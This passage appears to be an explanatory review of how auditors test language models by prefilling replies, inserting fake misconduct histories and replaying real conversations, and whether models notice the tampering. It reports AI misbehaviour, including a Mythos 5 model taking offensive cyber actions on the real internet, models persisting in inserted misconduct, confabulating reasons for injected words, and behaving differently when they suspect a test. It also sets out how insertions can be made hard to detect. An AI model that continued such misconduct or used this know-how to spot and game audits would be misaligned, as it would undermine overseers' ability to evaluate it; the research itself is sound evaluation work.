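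On this measure, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. These scores run up to 10, unlike the results from the 500 histories, which are rates. Anthropic considers the audit's scores useful mainly for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. Even the comparison isn't fully controlled, since the investigator decides when to insert turns and what they contain. If it tried harsher insertions on models that had resisted milder ones, the scores would understate how well those models resist.

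In its card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model improved on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in most respects, including risky behavior that the model starts on its own, but became more susceptible to prefills. The increase was small, but it suggests that training can make a model less likely to start misbehaving without making it better at stopping.

### A bad start and a failure to recover

That difference limits what a continuation test can prove. Let a be the probability that a model starts to misbehave during a task, and c the probability that it continues after each misaligned action. If c is the same at every step, the average number of misaligned actions per task is

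a · (1 + c + c² + …) = a / (1 − c)

The test estimates only c. Suppose one model starts to misbehave in one task in a million and then continues 42% of the time, as Claude 3 Haiku did. Another starts in one task in 1,000 and continues 6% of the time, as GPT-5.2 did. The model that starts more often looks far better in the continuation test, yet it would take about 600 times as many misaligned actions per task. (The starting rates here are invented, since nobody has measured them for these models.)

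The estimate of c may be wrong for misconduct that the model starts itself. A model that takes a forbidden action on its own has probably found some justification for it, and is likely to use the same justification for the next step. It has no such commitment to actions that Gemini wrote, so real misconduct would be more persistent than the test suggests. But an inserted history can also make the test overstate persistence, because several turns without objection from the user may imply that the user approves.

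Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by starting from misconduct that really happened. Anthropic did so in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents in which its models had taken offensive actions. In one incident, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, but Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. A mistaken belief about the setting therefore doesn't fully explain what the model did. This evidence covers only one incident, but Anthropic has published the transcript so that others can test their own explanations on it.

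### Replaying real conversations

To estimate how often a model starts to misbehave, evaluators need ordinary conversation histories. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take these from real use by having a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had with its predecessor. One advantage over invented scenarios is that the models suspected a test about as rarely as in real use, and much less often than in conventional evaluations. Williams and two of the same colleagues published an earlier version of the idea in 2025.

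Their finding that inherited turns added little error rests on a comparison of rates. Let r(X→Y) be the rate of some misbehavior when model X replies to conversations from model Y's release, and r(X) the rate when X is really in use. For GPT-5.4 and conversations with GPT-5.2, the ratio of the predicted rate to the true one splits into two parts:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [ r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4) ] · [ r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4) ]

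The left bracket compares simulated replies with real ones from the same model, so it measures the error from imperfect simulation. The right bracket keeps the model and the simulation fixed and changes only the source of the conversations. This part of the error turned out to be comparatively small. It also includes any change over time in what users ask, so the effect of inherited turns alone could be larger or smaller. The two errors can cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both brackets are close to 1.

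A replay gives little evidence about whether a model recovers after misbehaving, because its histories contain misconduct only as often as the earlier model produced it. The main forecasts also leave out traffic from OpenAI's API and its coding agent, Codex, where long chains of actions are most likely. When a model uses tools, a replay has to reproduce files and websites as they were at the time. Williams and colleagues got promising results simulating such tools for agents inside OpenAI.

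Some of Anthropic's audit scenarios combine replays with continuation tests by asking the investigator to continue real sessions in which a model had acted destructively or recklessly. Anthropic uses real sessions sparingly, partly because text from one model is unusual input for another, and partly because the audit could overfit to a single situation.

Outside researchers don't have the private conversations, but they can use public ones. OpenAI tested this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. Five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, wrote new final replies, and the researchers graded them for 19 kinds of misbehavior. According to Williams and colleagues, the forecasts were weaker than those from private data but still informative. People may be less willing to share sensitive conversations, and AI use has changed since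 these were shared.

### What outside auditors can still run

Auditors who can't force the beginning of a reply can still use continuation tests and replays, which need only a history of finished turns. Many of the most capable models now disallow forced openings. For their June 2026 study, Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted them on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Eight had enough stable preferences for the main experiment: three from the Claude 4.5 generation, three from Google, and one each from Qwen and DeepSeek.

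Anthropic began withdrawing forced openings with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Before that, it allowed them only with the model's extended reasoning switched off. Outside auditors can still insert complete turns, but in the September card Anthropic calls an unfinished turn a more powerful technique. In some of its own sessions with Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also prefilled the model's reasoning, which commercial customers can't do. An outside auditor therefore can't fully reproduce the published scores.

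| What an auditor might try | Result on the newest Claude models |
|---|---|
| Insert finished assistant turns | Works |
| Write the start of the final reply | Error |
| Write the start of the reasoning | Not available |
| Edit the history before a piece of the model's own reasoning | Error, unless the auditor agrees to drop that reasoning |
| Continue a session from an unrelated account | Works, but without the original reasoning |

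Anthropic applies the rules on editing to every account using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For Claude Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it applies them only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. Two auditors could therefore send the same edited session to Opus 5.5 and get an error or a reply depending on when their accounts were created. Auditors can still add to a real session, since Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* advises developers to put new instructions in a later system message instead of changing an earlier one.

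Dropping the reasoning lets an edited session run, but it changes the test because the model receives the earlier actions without the reasoning that led to them. It may then be less able to identify an earlier step as a mistake, a misunderstanding or part of a plan. The limit on sharing reasoning between accounts also makes replication harder. If one group finds that a model persists in misconduct, a second group can rerun the visible transcript, but without the original reasoning.

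Some outside auditors get more access by agreement. In its sabotage study, the UK institute could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models, but not GPT-5's. Without such an agreement, auditors can run all versions of these tests only on models whose weights they can download, and those results may not hold for a closed model with different safety training.

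## Can the model tell that it did not write the opening?

Researchers who force an opening or insert a turn want the model to continue as if it had written the words itself. If the model notices the insertion, it may behave well for that reason alone, which could mislead an evaluator. Wang and colleagues call the ability to notice such text "prefill awareness". They measure detection, which is whether the model says, when asked, that somebody inserted the text, and resistance, which is whether its continuation moves away from the direction the text set.

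### What a model has to go on

The sequence doesn't label tokens by author, so a model can't determine with certainty who wrote them. If it samples an opening that it writes once in a million replies, its activations are exactly the same as if a researcher had forced that opening, and it would be equally likely to deny writing it in either case. It can detect, however, that the words were unlikely for it in that context. In practice this is a good clue, because a model rarely writes an opening that it gives a very low probability.

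To use the clue, the model needs an estimate of what it would have written. It could work this out afresh from the conversation. It could also compare the opening with its own earlier predictions, because a transformer predicts the next token at every position, and later tokens can draw on the activations behind those predictions.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Claude models. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model typically said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, adding a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 called the word an accident significantly less often, and sometimes made up a reason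 why bread had come to mind.

Adding a vector for a different word had less effect, and adding the forced word's vector only at the follow-up question did not have a similar effect. The model's answer therefore depends partly on its activations from before the forced word, as it would if the model were checking the word against an earlier intention. Lindsey also had the model copy out the sentence, to make sure that the vector had not overwritten what the model had read.

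The experiment used one wording of the question and 50 pairs of sentences and words. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. A random word is also about as conspicuous as a prefill can be. An auditor's prefill is usually a fluent, on-topic sentence, which should be harder to spot.

### Entropy on a model's own text

A model might also react to foreign text without anyone asking about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token:

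H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If their probabilities are 99% and 1%, it is 0.06 nats.

In post-trained models, entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had written than on other text. Some of this difference comes from the kind of text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages, but web pages are harder to predict. In a fairer comparison, five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on the other models' answers. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

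The base version of Llama showed no such advantage, but it was reading the chat version's answers rather than its own. OLMo-3 32B is a better control because its developers published a checkpoint from each stage of training. Its base checkpoint had essentially no advantage on its own text. The advantage appeared after the model learned to imitate example replies, at first only in the assistant's turn. Later stages extended it to text outside that turn.

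Part of the explanation is that unlikely tokens make a model less certain about what comes next. The surprise of a token w is S = −log p(w). Asvin G. and Lindsey added single tokens of varying probability to fixed contexts and compared the entropy before (H) and after (H′). The change roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

When a model samples its own tokens, their average surprise is Σ p(v) · (−log p(v)), which is the entropy H. The first term on the right therefore averages to zero, while surprising tokens that the model did not sample make it positive. The slope a was similar for chat prompts, web text and the base model. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in the chat format, so entropy falls in the chat format even when a token is only as surprising as expected.

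Suppose, with invented values, that a is 0.1, β is −0.2 and the entropy is 0.5 nats. A token of average surprise lowers the entropy to 0.4, but a token with 2% probability raises it to about 0.74. A chat model would become more certain as it generates its own words and less certain after an unlikely forced opening. Steering the activations toward the model's internal representation of high surprise also raised entropy, which suggests that this representation helps cause the effect.

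A forced opening can also conflict with what the model had planned to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and did the same for seven other subjects, such as sports and philosophers. Across 50 samples of each prompt, the chat model kept choosing the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied much more. The chat model's topic was largely determined before it wrote the first token.

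They then forced an opening such as "Haggis is" after the open question and compared it with the same words after a request to describe haggis, where the model had produced them itself. Over roughly the next 300 tokens, the chat model's entropy was higher after the open question for all eight subjects. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because naming a food narrows down an open question. This comes close to comparing forced words directly with the same words freely chosen, though the question also differs.

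### What happens when someone asks

A model can show higher entropy without being able to report the insertion. Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to answer a question and then say whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. They focused on five subjects where a short forced opening led the model to say yes with a probability of 56% to 99%.

A transformer writes each token using numbers, called keys and values, that it has stored for the earlier tokens. To find out what the verdict depended on, the researchers replaced the numbers stored for the open question with those for the request to describe haggis, and left the numbers for the answer unchanged. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 1% for four subjects and to 16% for the fifth.

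The same replacement could also produce false alarms. After the model had freely answered the open question, replacing the numbers made it disown its answer for all eight subjects. That count is generous because it includes every subject for which the replacement worked at any of several moments. Replacing the numbers from the first token of the answer onward worked for five of the eight.

The replacement changed the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model judged the answer. The model therefore seems to compare question and answer only when it needs a verdict, whereas surprise affects entropy as the model reads the text. The researchers also separated the part of the replacement's effect that lay along the internal directions for entropy and surprise from the rest. That part did not change the verdict by itself, and the rest was enough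 to reproduce the full effect. Explicit detection thus uses a different mechanism from the one that raises entropy.

Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored numbers as the model's intention, but those numbers also encode the question. An answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis, so this mismatch could cause the false alarms without any stored intention. That explanation works less well for the open question, where the model flagged haggis even though any food would fit. For an auditor, this dispute matters less than the fact that the two mechanisms are separate, because it means a model can react to a forced opening without reporting it.

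### Detection and resistance come apart

Wang and colleagues measured both responses using harmless preferences, because a model that backs away from harmful text may just be refusing it. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 questions, such as whether to knit a scarf or fold origami. The researchers removed duplicates and added back a few, which left 1,527. For each model, they kept only the questions on which its preference was stable, 652 in the case of Claude Opus 4.5.

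They then inserted an argument for the option the model did not prefer, in its reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. After the model replied, they asked whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged an untouched reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of insertions in the reasoning and 66% at the start of the answer, with false alarms on at most 4% of untouched replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) detected almost none. All of these models are at least about a year old.

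Across models, places and directions of argument, detection and resistance hardly correlated (r = 0.08). But that figure compares average rates. It doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 was more likely to resist in the particular replies where it detected the insertion. The published shares allow a rough calculation:

| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Resisted | Resisted, if detected | Resisted, if not detected |
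|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 48% | about 68% | about 38% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 19% | about 20% | about 18% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 33% | about 55% | about 31% |

In two of the three places, detection and resistance went together to some extent. This doesn't show that detection caused the resistance, because the question came after the reply, and a model that had reversed its position could treat the reversal as a sign of tampering. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had disowned an earlier turn, it cited a contradiction of this kind half the time.

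### Style and preference

Different features of the text affect the two responses. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted arguments without changing their content. The rewording multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 turns a 10% chance into 34%. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds by less than two in these three models. For Gemini 3 Flash, however, detection depended on the direction of the argument and not at all on its style.

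Resistance showed the opposite pattern. Rewording made little consistent difference, but arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 6.5 to 32, depending on the model. This is partly true by definition, since a model can only resist an argument for its preference by abandoning that preference. But Opus 4.5 also resisted more often on questions where its unforced answers had been more consistent, even though it detected insertions equally often on all questions. Much of the resistance therefore looks like the model returning to a preference it already had, which doesn't require it to notice the insertion.

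The researchers found the same when more was at stake, repeating the test with 331 questions about ethics and matters such as seeking power. When they inserted text into its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted in 86.8% of cases, up from 48.7% on the harmless questions. Its balanced accuracy at detecting insertions fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. This measure averages the share of insertions the model detects and the share of untouched replies it accepts, so guessing would give 50%. Almost none of its 493 resisting replies described the text as inserted. Some called it overthinking or a mistake, and others said the question was leading.

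If a model rejects an objectionable opening but still accepts it as its own, awareness of the prefill is unlikely to explain the rejection. Whether the rejection reflects the model's values is a separate question.

### The wording of the question

How often a model detects an insertion also depends on how researchers ask. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it detected 95% of insertions in its reasoning. Its balanced accuracy on earlier turns rose from near chance to about 70% when it could reason or had read an explanation of how prefilling works. In every condition, it did worse when the question didn't mention prefilling than it did with the standard wording.

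Warning the model before it replied had an even broader effect, raising detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But it also made Opus 4.5 abandon some positions that nobody had tampered with. For earlier turns, this happened in 12% of untouched conversations, compared with 1% without the warning.

The 95% figure comes from the imitation reasoning section that Wang and colleagues opened in Claude's visible reply. In 97% of its explanations for these cases, Opus 4.5 cited the odd structure, mainly the visible marker that opens the section. But the untouched replies printed as examples for this condition contain the same marker, and a balanced accuracy of 96% means that the model said it had not written at most 8% of the untouched replies in this condition. The marker therefore can't be the whole reason the model disowned the replies with forced openings.

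### Long histories and false clues

In the tests that ask models to continue a history of misconduct, Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier turns were not its own. It may have recognized that it didn't write them, or it may disown serious misconduct whoever committed it. Wang and colleagues had no control to separate these explanations, because they had no comparable histories in which Opus 4.5 had really misbehaved.

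On a set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Without that work as a control, the researchers could have mistaken this for excellent detection. Explaining prefilling in detail in the question raised the model's balanced accuracy on these tasks from 54% to 86%, so it could distinguish its own work under some conditions.

No model was good at this in every setting. With the basic question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on software tasks and 52% on casual chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. Some models also tended to claim successful work as their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it remembered the whole thought process behind a software fix that Sonnet 4.5 had written.

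Other clues came from the test software. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for running evaluations, stored an identifier with each of GPT-5.2's messages. When the researchers reloaded the messages, Inspect passed these identifiers to the tested model as encoded tags. The program's normal view of a conversation didn't show the tags, so a person checking the transcripts would have missed them. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing the tags shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

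Wang and colleagues compared 14 models on the same 198 conversations, in versions with and without one replaced assistant turn. Opus 4.6 did best and would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than chance. But the original turns came from public datasets, so the test measures whether a model can spot a turn that doesn't fit the conversation, not whether it recognizes its own writing.

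When the researchers only asked the models to continue these conversations, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only models that mentioned tampering, each in less than 1% of its replies. An evaluator who finds no complaints in the continuations has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the models could have detected the insertions.

### Altered reasoning

Open reasoning models seem poor at noticing changes to their reasoning. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B rarely flagged edits while solving mathematics problems. The models were more likely to notice an edit that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

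In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) extended this to four open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They changed half of the reasoning texts and warned the models that they might have done so. Most accuracies were only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and many were statistically indistinguishable from it. On two of the three question sets, accuracy was usually this low even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. Without the warning, the models did no better than chance.

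The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than changes to another model's. Napa and colleagues conclude that any success came from a general ability to spot odd reasoning. When told that a single step had changed and asked which one, the models located an irrelevant added step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a reworded or missing step only a few percent of the time. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes earlier research that found a similar weakness in ordinary language models, which could fix an error once they knew where it was but struggled to find the first one.

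This is encouraging for auditors who force the start of an open model's reasoning, as in the search for topics that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss. But an auditor's opening usually aims to change what the model decides, and in 2025 models noticed such edits more often than other kinds. Napa and colleagues also expect the leading closed models to do better than the ones they could test.

Models can also explain away words they did not choose. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) had 19 open models answer simple questions and replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "canoe", as they wrote. In all 19 models, tokens after a replacement had higher surprisal than those in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats on average. Depending on the model, they remarked that a word was out of place in 1% to 46% of replies, but they said that somebody had substituted it in fewer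 than 0.1% of all replies. Models that commented usually blamed a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

The rise in surprise is weak evidence that the model recognizes it did not write the opening, because a stray word like "canoe" makes any sentence harder to continue. The false explanations matter more, because if an auditor forces an opening and then asks the model why it said that, the model may invent a reason for words the auditor wrote.

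A stronger intervention can change a model's account of what the user asked. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked for a haiku about a cellphone but injected the topic of quarks into the model's processing. The model reasoned about elementary particles and wrote a haiku about a quark. When they made it quote the request word for word, its quotation contained the injected topic. No warning they tried corrected this.

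### The same words, forced and chosen

A forced opening gives the right distribution for replies to this prompt that would have begun with those exact words. Auditors usually want to know what happens when the model arrives at the words by itself because something in the conversation made them likely. In that case, its activations already favor the words before it writes them. After a forced opening, they may favor something else, and the model continues with higher entropy and sometimes reverses course. Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore warn that behavior after a prefill is not the same as natural behavior, which complicates using prefills in evaluation.

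This does little to distort an audit meant to recover a fact, but it is a more serious problem when an evaluator wants to estimate a rate, such as how often a model continues misconduct. None of these studies measured how much such a rate changes when the model writes the earlier words itself.

The most effective way so far to avoid detection is to match the model's style. Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the insertions five of the tested model's own replies to imitate. Opus 4.5 then detected 6% of insertions in its reasoning and none in the other two places. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate fell from 89% to 4% in the reasoning and from 66% to 3% at the start of the answer. The insertions still contained arguments against the models' preferences, so an auditor can match a model's style without weakening the content of an opening. These figures are for the standard question, and a model that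 could reason about whether it wrote the text might still detect more.

Resistance also fell, but less. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection and resistance separately, since a low detection rate doesn't show that a model went along with the text. They also advise evaluators to check raw requests for hidden tags, and they encourage developers to measure prefill awareness before releasing a model.

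An auditor who can see token probabilities can also compare several wordings of the same opening and avoid those with individual tokens the model gives very low probability, as the fitted line suggests. But an opening that the model would have written anyway adds little to ordinary sampling, as happened with the agent in *AuditBench* that wrote its own prefills. The best candidates therefore say something unusual for the model in its typical wording.

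Auditors can also ask about the insertion in a copy of the conversation that ends right after the inserted text, so that the model has no later reversal to use as a clue. They could then compare how the model behaves after openings it detects with how it behaves after openings it doesn't.

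## Do the answers show the model's values or the opening's?

An opening can mislead an auditor even when the model doesn't detect that somebody inserted it. Language models learn from text by many kinds of writers, and the first words of a passage are good evidence of what kind of person is writing. If a reply begins with contempt for the user, its writer is probably contemptuous, so a model that predicts text well will continue in the same voice.

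An auditor looking for a fact can often ignore this question, as with the names and dates that Casademunt and colleagues got from censored models speaking as an "unbiased AI". But a value belongs to a speaker, so the auditor needs to know whose it is.

### How an opening selects a speaker

Treat the persona as an unknown that the model infers from the text so far. After a prompt x and an opening s, Bayes' rule gives

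P(persona | x, s) ∝ P(s | x, persona) · P(persona | x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we compute the right side for each persona and divide by the total. Suppose there are only two. Before the reply starts, a hostile character has a probability of 1% and the usual assistant has 99%. The hostile character would use this opening in 10% of its replies, and the assistant in one reply in 10,000. The two products are 0.001 and 0.000099, so the opening raises the hostile character's probability to 0.001/0.001099, or about 91%. The continuation comes from a mixture of the two:

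P(y | x, s) = Σ P(persona | x, s) · P(y | x, s, persona)

The model would reply as the hostile character once in 100 responses if the auditor didn't force the opening. Forcing it raises the rate to nine in ten, and the auditor might conclude that the model is hostile despite its usual politeness.

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the hostile character begins at one in a million, the same opening raises it to only about 0.1%, and the auditor mostly sees the assistant trying to continue sensibly from an odd start. But safety training also makes the assistant less likely to use such words, which makes them stronger evidence that another character is speaking. If the assistant would use them only once in a billion replies, the hostile character's probability rises to 99%.

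Longer openings usually select more strongly, because the evidence adds up over tokens:

log odds after s = log odds before s + Σ log [ P(sₜ | x, s₁…sₜ₋₁, hostile) / P(sₜ | x, s₁…sₜ₋₁, assistant) ]

A forced opening can make a hostile character much more likely even if no single word sounds hostile. If each of ten tokens is twice as likely to come from a hostile character as from a non-hostile one, together they multiply the odds of the hostile character by 1,024.

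This is an idealization. Nobody has shown that a model keeps a list of personas and applies Bayes' rule to it, and the assistant could also say hostile things as a joke or in a quotation. Some training results fit the idea, though. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses models that learned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests and then expressed a wish to harm people. Models trained on explicit requests for insecure code didn't become hostile in this way. The code was nearly the same in both cases, but only unrequested flaws are evidence of a malicious author.

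### What each view makes of a confession

How much a forced confession shows depends on what a language model is, and researchers disagree about that. One view treats the model as a simulator that can produce many characters and has no character of its own. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the game of 20 questions. A model asked to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object, so if the user regenerates the final answer, it may name a different object that also fits. They suggest that a conversation similarly narrows the range of possible characters without the model committing to one.

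On this view, a confession shows that the model can play a character who would confess. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that when users push a chatbot into threats or abuse, they reveal what the base model can imitate rather than an entity with its own agenda, because the base model has no "true authentic voice". However, they were writing about base models and say it is unclear how far the view holds after further training.

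They also offer a test. When a model answers the same question many times, its answers should vary widely if it is making something up and be similar if it has stored a false belief. An auditor can regenerate a confession in the same way, and if the secret goal changes every time, the model probably invented it.

Even if a model gives the same goal each time, that goal could come from fiction. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differs from other AI assistants, and forced it to begin with seemingly private reasoning about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, planned to keep quiet about it, and then gave an ordinary answer. Making paperclips is the stock example of an AI's goal in stories about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's training rewarded this goal, and think the model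 picked a typical secret for a fictional AI. The forced opening already included a secret goal and the need to hide it, so the model only had to fill in what the goal was.

Marks and colleagues hold the second view, in which post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and refines its traits. The model's picture of what the Assistant believes and wants then largely determines how the product behaves. An opening can alter this picture without replacing the Assistant. For example, if a reply starts by agreeing to a request, the model infers that the Assistant is the kind of character who agrees. The two personas in the calculation above could therefore be two versions of the same assistant.

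A confession carries more weight on this view than on the first, because an answer drawn from the model's picture of the Assistant would help predict behavior. But the model was also trained on many stories about AI, and the confession alone doesn't show whether it came from those stories or from the picture of the Assistant.

The researchers are unsure whether the Assistant's traits explain everything. At one extreme, the underlying model could have its own aims and use the Assistant as a mask, so a confession in the Assistant's voice might not reveal those aims. They also describe a case in which the model deceives users but no character lies. The model can speak as Alice, who knows events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. A forced opening in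 Alice's style could recover the facts. An opening that made the model admit to lying would produce a false confession, since neither character lied.

A third view is that training changes how the model relates to its character. Asvin G. and Lindsey call this a shift from simulation to enaction. Post-training typically trains only the Assistant's words, and often scores them by their results, so the model may come to treat them as its own actions rather than as text to predict. In one experiment, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write as eight personas and then read the texts under each persona's instructions. The model was less uncertain about the next token when the writing and reading personas matched, and least uncertain when both were the default Assistant. The effect was much weaker in the base model.

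If they are right, there is more reason to attribute a value to the model when the Assistant expresses it unprompted than when a character evoked by an opening does. But their persona results don't establish this, because the model has also had far more practice with the default Assistant than with a pirate, and that alone could make it more certain.

Marks and colleagues report a result that is hard to explain if a trained model is only a neutral simulator. They wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks, one it usually likes and one harmful request it dislikes, and said a coin flip would decide which one it got. The message stopped just before the result of the flip, and the model wrote the rest. In one example, it chose the side leading to the task it liked 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, which used five tasks of each kind and swapped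 heads and tails, it gave a substantially higher probability to the side leading to the preferred task. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

The opening in this test didn't suggest an answer, and the model was writing the user's words rather than speaking as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues still see three possible explanations. The model itself may have acquired preferences, the Assistant's traits may leak into other speakers, or the model may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. The preference would be useful for prediction under all three, though they differ on whose preference it is.

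### When researchers force an opinion

Surveys of models' political opinions show how easily a forced answer can depend on the method. Many researchers give the model a multiple-choice question and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and so on as the first token, without letting it write a reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six models with 414 questions about public issues, asking each question ten times with the options in different orders. The most probable letter differed from the choice in the written answer 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

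Refusals caused much of the mismatch. A model that is about to decline still gives each letter some probability, so the method records an opinion that the model would not have expressed. The prompt's format could also affect the recorded opinion. When the instructions included an unrelated sample question with the answer "C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% without the sample. The written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the researchers altered the questions, except in one model whose written and first-token answers already matched.

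When a model is scored by its first token, the letter A might be its answer or just the first word of "A possible answer could be C". Forcing an opening that announces an answer can remove this ambiguity. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge and reasoning questions in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% by its first token alone and 72.1% after a neutral opening. Adding an instruction to the prompt instead raised the score to 70.2%, so the low score mostly reflected how the model begins its sentences.

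The researchers could tell that the opening helped because the questions had right answers. Opinions can't be checked that way, and the benefit may not carry over to them. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had open models answer political surveys as particular American or German voters, using eight methods. One method forced the reply to begin with "My answer is". They reversed the order of the options or replaced their names with letters, then measured how well each simulated voter's answers agreed, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. For the largest models, the forced opening scored 0.32, barely above the 0.27 for plain first-token probabilities. Letting the model write freely and then classifying its answer scored 0.76. Because the models were imitating voters, these results show how stable the methods are but don't reveal the models' own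 politics.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) reports that first-token results closely matched those from repeated sampling in a survey with fixed options. But both methods can share the bias of that restricted format, so the match doesn't show that the model would take the same position in an ordinary conversation.

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of forcing models to answer the Political Compass Test, whose 62 propositions allow agreement or disagreement but no neutral answer. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they found had instructed models to pick an option. Without that instruction, the most compliant of their ten models gave a usable answer to 75.8% of the propositions, and four models never did. In 95 of 100 sampled unusable answers, the model stressed that it could not express an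 opinion.

They then asked two models to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed in free text with 19 propositions it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and a Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This one-sided pattern suggests that the formats favor different answers, so neither result can simply be treated as the model's real politics. GPT-3.5 also contradicted itself on 23 propositions in the multiple-choice format when the researchers replaced phrases like "your opinion" with "your view".

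The models gave the same answer to other propositions no matter how the researchers asked. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the models fell somewhere between one stable persona and a wide range of characters. They recommend limiting any claim about a model's values to the setting of the test.

### Do newer models have steadier opinions?

Those models are long obsolete, and later ones seem steadier in some respects. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced tests, arguing that results lean in the same direction across different questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites research in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in results and the phrasing under 2%. Comparisons between models can therefore be fairly reliable even if estimates of each model's exact position aren't.

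Barmettler's study shows that a consistent result on one kind of test may not carry over to another. On a questionnaire for Swiss voters, models agreed more with parties on the left. Averaged over eight leading models, the correlation between how far right a party stood and how much the model agreed with it was −0.77. Barmettler then gave the same models official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or no. The average correlation was then +0.34, with the most agreement near the center, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted. Grok 4.20 voted yes only three times and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at about the same rate, which looks more like caution about change than an ideology.

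With only eight models, the study could have missed a moderate link between questionnaire answers and votes. Both tests also required a fixed answer without explanation, so the study doesn't show how the models would answer without those constraints.

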